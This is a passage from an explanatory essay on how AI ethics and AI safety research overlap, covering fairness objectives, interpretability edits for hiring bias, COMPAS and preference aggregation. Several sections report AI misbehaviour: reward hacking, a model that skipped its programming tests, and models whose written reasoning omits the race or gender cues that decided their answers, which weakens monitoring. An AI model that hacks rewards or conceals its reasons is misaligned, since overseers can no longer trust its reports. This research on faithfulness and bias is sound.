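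Some AI safety researchers have read the paper. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field's research, cites it alongside the original. Dobbe, who trained as an engineer and was one of AI Now's first postdoctoral researchers, has continued to make the argument. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe responded to the International AI Safety Report from the standpoint of system safety, an older engineering discipline.

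Proxy targets loosely pass the first step of the three-step test. Both fields discuss proxies, although AI ethics researchers write more often about biased labels or validity, and AI safety researchers about reward hacking. The problem clearly passes the second step but not yet the third. Jacobs and Wallach took their tests from political science, education and psychology, and nobody seems to have used them to stop a model from hacking its reward. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) comes closest, applying their framework to language models that grade other models' work. Developers also use such grades as training targets, so a validity test could reveal a loophole before a model finds it.

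### Average error and the worst-off group

Sometimes the target is right and the system still learns the wrong thing, because its training data contain too few examples of some people or situations. Suppose 95% of a speech recogniser's users have a common accent and an error rate of 2%. The other 5% have a rarer accent and an error rate of 40%. The average error is:

```
0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 1.9% + 2.0% = 3.9%
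```

A company that reports 96.1% accuracy is telling the truth, but the product is close to useless for one user in twenty. Ordinary training encourages this, because it looks for the model with the lowest average loss, where loss is a number that says how wrong a prediction is. The alternative is to look for the model whose worst group does best:

```
average objective:      minimise  (sum over groups of  group's share × group's expected loss)
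worst-group objective:  minimise  (largest expected loss of any group)
```

Suppose a second model makes 5% errors on the common accent and 10% on the rare one. Its average error is 5.25%, which is higher than the first model's, so ordinary training selects the first. Training with the worst-group objective selects the second, because its error rate on the rare accent is 10% rather than 40%.

Choosing the second model for fairness also protects against distribution shift. If the product becomes popular abroad and half its users have the rarer accent, the first model's average error rises from 3.9% to 21%, while the second's rises only to 7.5%. The average loss over any mixture of groups can't exceed the loss of the worst group, so a model with a low worst-group loss keeps a low average loss however the mixture changes. AI ethics researchers concerned about the minority and AI safety researchers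 concerned about changing conditions can therefore minimise the same quantity.

A drawback of this objective is that it favors a model with 39% error for everybody over the first model, since 39% is less than 40%, even though almost all users would be far worse off. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, accept that they inherit this kind of objection from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. Critics have long called that principle extremely risk-averse.

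Hashimoto and his co-authors begin with a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents, much like one of the examples in "Concrete Problems". They add that people who get bad service tend to leave, so the next version of the model has less data from them and serves them even worse. In a simulation with two groups that started at equal size and with similar accuracy, small random differences were enough to start this cycle. After 500 rounds, ordinary training had almost no data from one group.

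Companies often don't know which group a user belongs to, so the same paper proposes a method that protects every possible group above a certain size. In practice, the method ignores examples the model already handles well and gives extra weight to those with high losses. The researchers tested it on an autocomplete tool for tweets, where paid participants copied tweets in African-American or Standard American English. After simulating how users would come and go, they estimated that, for African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people who would keep using the tool rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

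They warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the examples with high losses may not match the groups that have actually suffered discrimination. An attacker could also feed in bad data that looks like it comes from a neglected minority. A defence that throws out unusual examples might throw out data from real minorities, so safeguards for fairness and safeguards against attack can conflict.

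### The bird experiment

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues applied the worst-group objective to larger neural networks, this time with known groups. In their best-known test, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land, so a model can get most of the pictures right from the background alone.

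They ran two similar tests. In one, a model predicted whether celebrities in photographs had blond or dark hair, and blond men were rare. In the other, a model predicted whether one sentence contradicted another, and words like "never" were a misleading clue.

At first, the new objective hardly helped on the celebrity and sentence tests. On the celebrity pictures, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either objective. The networks were large enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, including the rare examples, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero and there was little left to minimise. The models had memorised the rare examples without learning a rule that would work on new ones.

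The objective worked once the researchers also stopped the networks from memorising, either by penalising large internal weights or by ending the training early. These are the accuracies on new examples after they had tuned each method:

| Test | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Balanced groups: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
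|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Celebrities | 94.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Sentences | 82.8% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 11 to 41 percentage points, and average accuracy fell by 1 to 4. A simpler method, "balanced groups", trains the model on each group equally often. It did nearly as well on the pictures but failed on the sentences.

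Later work weakened the case for the new objective. Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reported in 2022 that balancing the data worked as well as more complicated methods on benchmarks of this kind. They also found that knowing which group each person belonged to mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. In health care, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) write in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that attempts to reduce bias by changing models or training methods have had mixed success, and they work on the data instead. The experiment's lasting lesson is probably that a model can have excellent average accuracy and still fail a predictable group of people.

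### Whether the idea crossed between the fields

Distribution shift passes the first two steps of the test more easily than proxy targets do. Both fields use the term. Among the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected, those on AI safety mostly study how performance declines, including when several agents interact or a system keeps learning, while those on AI ethics study how the shift affects fairness. The mathematics is the same in both fields for groups that researchers can list in advance.

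The third step is harder to judge, because much of the method came from outside both fields. Robust optimisation, which plans for the worst case within a set of possibilities, already had a large literature. Amodei and colleagues and Sagawa and her co-authors both cite Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 statistics paper on reweighting data when conditions change. Sagawa and her co-authors also took their version of the worst-group objective from earlier machine-learning papers on other kinds of shift. So far, the two fields seem to have borrowed separately.

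But the people and the money overlapped. Tatsunori Hashimoto and the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang worked on both the 2018 fairness paper and the 2019 bird paper, and both papers acknowledge an award from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) describes a four-year grant of $1,337,600 for research on AI safety and alignment. Liang's planned topics included defending models against attacks and getting them to recognise their own uncertainty, but not fairness. Open Philanthropy deliberately left his research directions open, and later gave another $1.5 million for research he led on AI safety and alignment.

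An AI safety funder therefore appears to have paid for a method that helps minority users, and the same laboratory then used a closely related method to address misleading clues in data. In fairness research, *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) cites the 2018 paper and extends the approach to cases where the records of people's groups contain errors. This is the best evidence so far that a technical idea has served both fields. However, the idea moved through one laboratory with flexible funding, which falls short of the two communities exchanging methods. The case also fits the finding that papers bridging the fields contain no work on robustness, since neither of the Stanford papers discusses AI ethics and AI safety as communities.

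The method solves only part of AI safety's problem, because someone has to name the groups or at least assume that each makes up a reasonable share of the training data. This is often possible when the groups differ by accent or hair colour. It is much harder when a model behaves well in every test and differently afterwards, because the training data may contain no examples of the situations in which its behaviour changes.

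## Explaining and editing what a model has learned

When nobody can list in advance the situations in which a model will fail, researchers in both fields want to find out how it reaches its decisions. Roytburg and Miller treat transparency in AI ethics and interpretability in AI safety as responses to the same problem, the opacity of large models. But AI ethics researchers mostly want explanations for the people a decision affects, while AI safety researchers want to find and change the process that produced the decision.

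### An explanation an applicant can use

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by stating what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant how much more income she needed. These explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change. The bank would not have to describe the model's internal logic, which may involve millions of variables and which companies often want to keep secret.

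To find a counterfactual, one looks for a small change to the applicant's data that flips the decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 30 under this invented rule:

```
score = income in £1,000s − 2 × debt in £1,000s + 10 if over 50
```

A 35-year-old with an income of £30,000 and debts of £5,000 scores 20. She would get the loan if she earned £10,000 more, if she paid off her debts, or if she were over 50. All three statements are true, but she can't act on the last one.

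Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search only among changes a person can make. They define recourse as the ability to change a model's decision by altering things within one's control, which rules out age. For a person with data x, they solve this problem:

```
minimise   cost of action a
so that    the model approves (x + a)
and        a is an action this person can take
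```

They study linear models, which add up weighted facts as the lender's rule does. For these models, a computer can either find the easiest action that would change the decision or prove that none exists. A 35-year-old with no debts and a fixed disability pension of £20,000 also scores 20, and she has no recourse until she is over 50. She could read the whole rule and still be unable to change the decision, so a transparent model doesn't necessarily give people recourse.

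### Breaking activations into features

Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the model transforms layer by layer. A single number in the list usually responds to many unrelated things. AI safety researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network, to rewrite each activation as a sum of features that are easier to interpret:

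```
activation = strength 1 × feature 1 + strength 2 × feature 2 + ... + constant + error
```

They build one in four steps:

1. Record the model's activations on a large amount of text.
2. Give the autoencoder many more features than an activation has numbers.
3. Train it to reproduce the activations, with a penalty for using many features at once. Most strengths are then zero for any given piece of text.
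4. Read the passages in which each feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "female-associated words in biographies".

The features' labels are human guesses, and the sum of the features doesn't fully reproduce the activation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the autoencoders had 64 times as many features as an activation had numbers, but still left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

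### Nurses and professors

Marks and his co-authors used these features to stop a classifier from relying on gender. Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues presented at the 2019 FAT* conference. Ustun and his co-authors presented their work on recourse at the same conference.

They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender therefore predicted the right answer perfectly, and nothing in the data favoured learning about professions instead. Next, they estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answers and found 67 that mattered. They read through all 67, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and set those 55 to zero. They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

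| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender (chance is 50%) | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, even though it had no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors to learn from. The researchers gave up on doing the same with individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

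The result is strong, but the test was small. It used Pythia-70M, a language model that was tiny even by 2024 standards, and only two professions. Marks and colleagues say the method doesn't require knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but they had set up the test themselves and knew to look for gender.

Samuel Marks and his colleagues used gender bias as a convenient stand-in for an AI safety problem that nobody could yet test directly. If people reward a model for answers they approve of, a model that behaves well and one that merely wins approval may score the same in training, just as a model that relied on profession and one that relied on gender would in this experiment. An Open Philanthropy alignment grant supported Marks's work.

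### Hiring decisions

A year later, Marks, by then at Anthropic, worked on hiring bias for its own sake. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender, such as names. Each prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

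In simple versions of the task, the models showed almost no bias when given these instructions. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. In one open model, Mistral Small 24B, adding details about Meta increased the gap between Black and white candidates from 2 points to 11.

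The bias in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the language on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which could have explained the direction of the bias. Removing names didn't solve the problem either. Models favoured anonymous candidates in alumni networks at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory.

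Other systems show the opposite bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier audit of software that retrieves résumés by comparing numerical summaries of texts. The software favored white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. Because the direction of bias varies between systems, an employer can't correct for it with a fixed bonus for one group. Human review may not catch the bias either. The same paper describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés alongside a simulated, racially biased AI and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

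### Removing a direction

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations. Their method relies on the observation that a model often represents a concept as a direction. One can find that direction by averaging the activations for two groups and subtracting one average from the other.

Imagine that an activation has only two numbers. Women's résumés average (7, 4) and men's (3, 4), so gender runs along the horizontal axis, and the midpoint between the groups is 5. Call the gender direction u, an arrow of length one, which here is (1, 0). The edit moves every activation to the midpoint along that direction and leaves the rest alone:

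```
new activation = activation − (position along u − midpoint) × u

woman's résumé:            (8, 6) − (8 − 5) × (1, 0) = (5, 6)
same résumé, man's name:   (4, 6) − (4 − 5) × (1, 0) = (5, 6)
```

The edit makes the two résumés identical, so the later steps of the calculation can't treat them differently. The second number, which might represent experience, is still 6.

A simpler edit sets the position along u to zero, which would turn both résumés into (0, 6). That also makes them equal, but moves them far from anything the model normally processes. In early tests, it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, which is one reason Karvonen and Marks used the midpoint.

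Real activations have thousands of numbers. The researchers found the race and gender directions using a separate set of invented scenarios and adjusted them for how much each number normally varies. They then applied the edit at every layer and every position in the text. They could edit only the four open models, because the method requires access to a model's internals. Bias fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. The edit also worked for the alumni networks, even though the scenarios used to find the directions didn't mention them. This is good evidence that the edit changed how the models represent race, not just how they react to particular names.

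### What survives the edit and what it destroys

A concept can survive the edit because it doesn't lie along a single direction. Suppose the model's activations for women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so subtracting the averages gives no direction to remove. But the model can still tell the groups apart by checking whether the two numbers have the same sign, because the edit removes only what a straight line can separate. The name is also still in the text, so if researchers edit just one layer, a later layer may recover the gender from it.

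A model whose decisions are fair may still represent a concept such as race internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave models 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Approval rates were the same for both groups. Inside the main model they studied, Gemma-3 12B, the difference between the activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end. When the researchers amplified that difference and added it back at a sensitive layer, they could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds. Training seems to have taught the model to ignore race when deciding, without removing information about race from its activations.

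But they added between 5 and 40 times the normal difference, so this is evidence of what the model could do under an extreme push and weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. They also failed to trace the difference to particular features with sparse autoencoders. The success with nurses and professors may not carry over easily to larger models and subtler signals.

An edit can also destroy useful information. In the two-number example, suppose experience moves an activation 4 units to the right and 3 up, a distance of 5. After the edit, only the 3 units up remain, making it harder for the model to tell experienced candidates from beginners. Something like this may have happened to the edited hiring models, which did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Scores fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.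 A bank might accept such a drop, but a hospital would have to be more careful because a patient's sex can be medically relevant.

Related edits help with other kinds of bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, on six models. Steering reduced bias against the dialect more than prompting or retraining a small part of each model did, but one measure of the bias fell by only 7% to 21%.

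### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's researchers used this method to catch the model that skipped its programming tests. The method works only if the reasoning mentions what decided the answer, and a fairness benchmark provided some of the first evidence that the reasoning may leave this out.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues wrote *BBQ* (2021) to test language models for nine kinds of social bias. Many of its questions describe two people and ask something that the text doesn't settle, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. When models at the time got these questions wrong, up to 77% of their errors matched a stereotype. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues adapted the questions for *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and found that models sometimes followed a stereotype without mentioning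 it in their reasoning. Samuel Bowman co-wrote both papers.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

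The hiring experiment had the same result. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. Its written reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender in any of the 63 cases. They suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, which a model has to work through step by step, than on résumés, where almost any decision can be given a plausible justification.

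Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such hidden influences. One language model suggests facts that might matter, and another rewrites each application with and without them. The researchers then check whether decisions shift and whether the reasoning cites the fact in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions:

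- In hiring, gender had a hidden effect in five models and race or ethnicity in five, usually of 3 to 5 percentage points. These effects favoured women and minority candidates.
- Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion.
- Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 points more often when the applicant seemed proficient in English, and 4.4 points more often when the application was formal in tone.

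People testing only for race and gender would have missed the effects of language and tone. But Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, so someone still has to decide which ones are wrong. About a third of the effects they found had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer hidden biases than the others, partly because it often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, sometimes only to call them irrelevant, which doesn't show that they had no effect on its decisions.

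Newer models give mixed results. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) used a measure from Matton and colleagues, the correlation between how much each fact changes a model's answers and how often its explanations credit that fact. The models did fairly well on 100 of the adapted bias questions. Two Qwen3.5 models scored 0.78 and 0.73, and a Gemma 4 model scored 0.62, where 1 is perfect. But when a user's hint changed the answer to a factual question, the explanations rarely credited the hint. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.23 for this on a separate scale from 0 to 1, and the Gemma model scored 0.12.

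Luo and colleagues also tried removing concepts from the question instead of from the model. They deleted whatever wasn't credited in the first explanation and asked again. On the bias questions, this raised Gemma's score to 0.82 but barely changed the smaller Qwen model's. Neither result is precise because there were so few questions.

These tests may be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. None of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Still, a company that monitors its models by reading their reasoning should expect to miss some of what influences them, especially in decisions that are easy to justify.

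### Which field learned from which

The hiring edit is the clearest case so far of a method crossing from AI safety to AI ethics, which is the last step of the three-step test. It reduced a kind of discrimination that AI ethics researchers had long studied, and it worked where instructions had failed. It may not satisfy those researchers, because the experiment left out detailed job descriptions and treated race as only Black or white and gender as only male or female.

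The idea behind this method began in work on protected attributes and passed through AI safety research before Karvonen and Marks used it against hiring bias. In 2020 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published a way to protect attributes such as gender by projecting them out of a model's representations. Ravfogel later worked with Nora Belrose on LEACE, a method that guarantees no linear classifier can recover the erased concept. Belrose then co-wrote the paper on why models refuse requests, a typical AI safety subject, and Karvonen and Marks took their midpoint edit from that paper.

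AI ethics also supplied tests such as Bias in Bios and BBQ. Without them, AI safety researchers would have had a harder time showing that their edits worked or that a model's written reasoning can mislead. This exchange of AI safety's methods for AI ethics' tests is trade in Galison's sense.

There is much less evidence that work on useful explanations has changed AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the lack of recourse among the concerns found almost only in AI ethics papers, and sparse autoencoders among the methods found only in AI safety papers. Some explanation methods, including counterfactuals, appear in both fields' papers. In 2025 AIES published Ayonrinde and Jaburi's philosophical account of what counts as an explanation in mechanistic interpretability, which could influence AI safety researchers. But a survey of papers could easily miss a laboratory that changed how it reports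 its findings without announcing it.

### What the rejected applicant gets

An AI ethics researcher could object that an internal edit doesn't help people the model has already harmed. Suppose a company discovers in June that its screening model prefers women, and edits the model to correct this. A man the model wrongly rejected in May still has no interview. He can't contest the decision because he doesn't know about the bias, and he learns nothing from the edit about what to do differently.

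One reply is that recourse wouldn't have helped him much either. The search that Ustun and colleagues propose leaves out facts that people can't change, so his gender would never have appeared in its results. He might have been advised to get another qualification, which would have left him to make up for the company's mistake. The edit protects every later applicant, including people who would never have complained.

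That is a good argument for making the edit, but it leaves open what the company owes the man it rejected in May. If the company kept its old applications, it could run them again with the genders swapped and list the people whose results change, as Karvonen and Marks did when they picked out the 63 résumés. It could then tell him that the model would have recommended an interview for a woman with the same résumé. He couldn't use that as advice, but it would give him grounds to contest the decision, which is one of the purposes Wachter and colleagues had in mind for such explanations. An employer has little reason to look for people who might sue it, though, unless a regulator or a court requires it to.

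## Deciding whose values a model should follow

Nearly everyone agrees that a model is wrong to treat two otherwise identical résumés differently because of the name at the top. In many other cases, people disagree about the right answer, and somebody has to decide whose view the model follows. AI ethics researchers encountered this problem with software that scores criminal defendants, and AI safety researchers with chatbots trained on people's preferences. In both cases, there are proofs that no method can meet every reasonable demand.

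### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, the reoffending software that Kate Crawford cited in her 2016 essay, comes from the company Northpointe and scores defendants from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, which mainly used them to decide whether to release people before trial. They counted any score above 4 as high risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. These are their results for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants:

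| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a high-risk label | 44.9% of non-reoffenders | 23.5% of non-reoffenders |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk label | 28.0% of reoffenders | 47.7% of reoffenders |
| Reoffended after getting a high-risk label | 63% of those labelled | 59% of those labelled |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label meant about the same for both groups, which is what the last row shows. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when one group reoffends more often than the other, a tool that satisfies Northpointe's standard must fail ProPublica's. Her proof uses four quantities:

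- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- **FPR**, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk.

They always obey this equation:

```
FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)
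```

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool catches 350 of them. Those 350 have to be 70% of everyone it labels high-risk, so it must label 500 people, including 150 who don't reoffend. In the second group it catches 210 of 300 reoffenders and wrongly labels 90 people:

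```
base rate 0.5:  FPR = 150/500 = 0.30
base rate 0.3:  FPR =  90/700 ≈ 0.13
```

A developer could raise the second group's false-positive rate to 0.30 by wrongly labelling 210 people as high-risk instead of 90. But if the tool still caught the same 210 reoffenders, only half of the high-risk labels in that group would be correct, compared with 70% in the first group. A judge would have a reason to treat the same label differently depending on the defendant's group.

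Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for probability scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They wanted three conditions to hold: a score of 60% should mean a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of these is approximately true. The result also applies to scores that people assign. Kleinberg and his co-authors deliberately didn't recommend which condition to give up.

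The choice should probably depend on what happens to people with a high-risk label. If the label added six months to a person's sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve about 1.3 months more, on average, than white defendants. If the label brought extra support instead, the white reoffenders whom the tool missed would have more to complain about. Chouldechova argues more generally that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

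The base rates are open to dispute because they measure arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates. Better data might therefore narrow the conflict between the two standards, but ProPublica's main finding seems to stand.

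### Turning many preferences into one score

Developers of chatbots often use people's preferences to teach a model how to behave. In the standard version of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
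3. They train the chatbot to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The usual reward model assumes that a bigger difference in scores means a more predictable choice:

```
chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))
```

If A scores 2 points higher, for example, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The score is a proxy, so the chatbot may learn to exploit its errors, as in reward hacking. Even a reward model that predicted every choice as well as possible would still reduce many people's opinions to a single number. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the method assumes people share one true set of preferences and treats their disagreements as noise.

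Sometimes a group has no consistent preference to find. Imagine that someone asks a chatbot whether to lend money to her brother. It could give direct advice, set out both sides, or refer her to a financial adviser. Three equally large groups of people rank these answers:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants help now | Advice | Both sides | Referral |
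| Dislikes being told what to do | Both sides | Referral | Advice |
| Wants a definite answer, ideally from an expert | Referral | Advice | Both sides |

Two of the three groups prefer giving advice over presenting both sides, two prefer presenting both sides over making a referral, and two prefer making a referral over giving advice. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each group's preferences are consistent.

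Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model does with disagreement. With enough comparisons, and if it can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by a voting rule from the eighteenth century called the Borda count:

```
Borda count of A = average chance that people prefer A to another answer
```

In the example, each answer beats one rival with two thirds of the votes and loses to the other with one third. These shares average to a Borda count of one half, so all three answers get the same reward. Because equal rewards don't favor any answer, the chatbot keeps whatever habit it had before this stage of training, which none of the three groups chose.

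Conitzer and his co-authors give an example in which the winner depends on the voting rule. Of 23 people, four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Majorities also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ranked pairs resolves this cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, A over B, and picks B.

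The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no voting rule avoids this kind of trouble altogether. He wanted a rule for ranking three or more options that works for any set of individual rankings, always produces a consistent overall ranking, and puts A above B if everyone does. He also wanted the overall order of A and B to depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always wins.

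The Borda count gives up the last condition, which causes trouble especially for chatbots because language models produce many rewordings of the same answer. Suppose 52% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Developers then add a slightly clumsier version of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. A still beats B by 52 to 48 in a direct comparison, but for every 100 people B now gets 148 points and A gets 104, so B wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can reduce the problem by giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. This method still requires someone to define what counts as similar.

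### Majorities that care less

A reward model also learns little about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If 80% of users find the information a minor nuisance (−1) and 20% find it very valuable (+10), including it has an average value of +1.2. But in direct comparisons, 80% of users would choose the response that leaves it out.

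One comparison per person can't always reveal whether people disagree. If people choose each of two answers half the time, they might not care which they get, or they might be evenly split between two strong opinions. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to tell these cases apart.

Giving more weight to strong feelings also has risks, since it would give people with the most extreme views the most influence and reward exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves a 3 but gives it a 0, which lowers the average from 5 to 4. Using the median would prevent this, because it is 6 in both cases.

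### What the two kinds of result have in common

The fairness and voting results each prove that no method can satisfy all of a set of conditions that seem reasonable individually. A developer who calls a model "fair" or "aligned" has therefore chosen, perhaps without noticing, which condition to give up.

The resemblance doesn't go much further. The fairness results are about predictions that later prove right or wrong, and the conflict disappears if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, and no later event shows which ranking was correct. Even predicting everyone's preferences perfectly would leave the same problem, though more agreement among people can help.

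The two problems fail the second step of the three-step test because their formal structures differ, so solving one wouldn't solve the other. The two fields have come closer together in experiments that ask the public what an AI system should do, which is partly why value alignment is the topic on which they most often meet in published papers.

### Letting the public write the rules

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, replaces many human comparisons of answers with comparisons made by a language model. The model compares two answers according to a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and developers train a reward model on its choices. The principles make the developer's values easier to see, but someone still has to write them.

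For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public which values a model should follow. They presented the work at FAccT. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region but not race, and excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them.

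Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and kept statements that met a cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other would score 0.475 and be dropped, even if most participants supported it. This step gave each group something close to a veto, but gave no such power to a minority spread across both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nonetheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

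About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

- Both did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.
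- The public's model had lower bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, the test of social stereotypes.
- When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer.
- The public's model was two to three percentage points less representative of American political opinion across the whole spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

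The lower bias scores are encouraging, but they may partly reflect the same reluctance to take sides, which often improves scores on BBQ. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and they did not specify how the models should handle conflicts between principles.

This experiment is a good candidate for the third step of the test because it applied a method from an AI safety company to a question from AI ethics, that of who gets to decide, and improved results on a fairness benchmark. It is less clear whether the experiment satisfied people who wanted more public control over AI.

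### Disagreement as data

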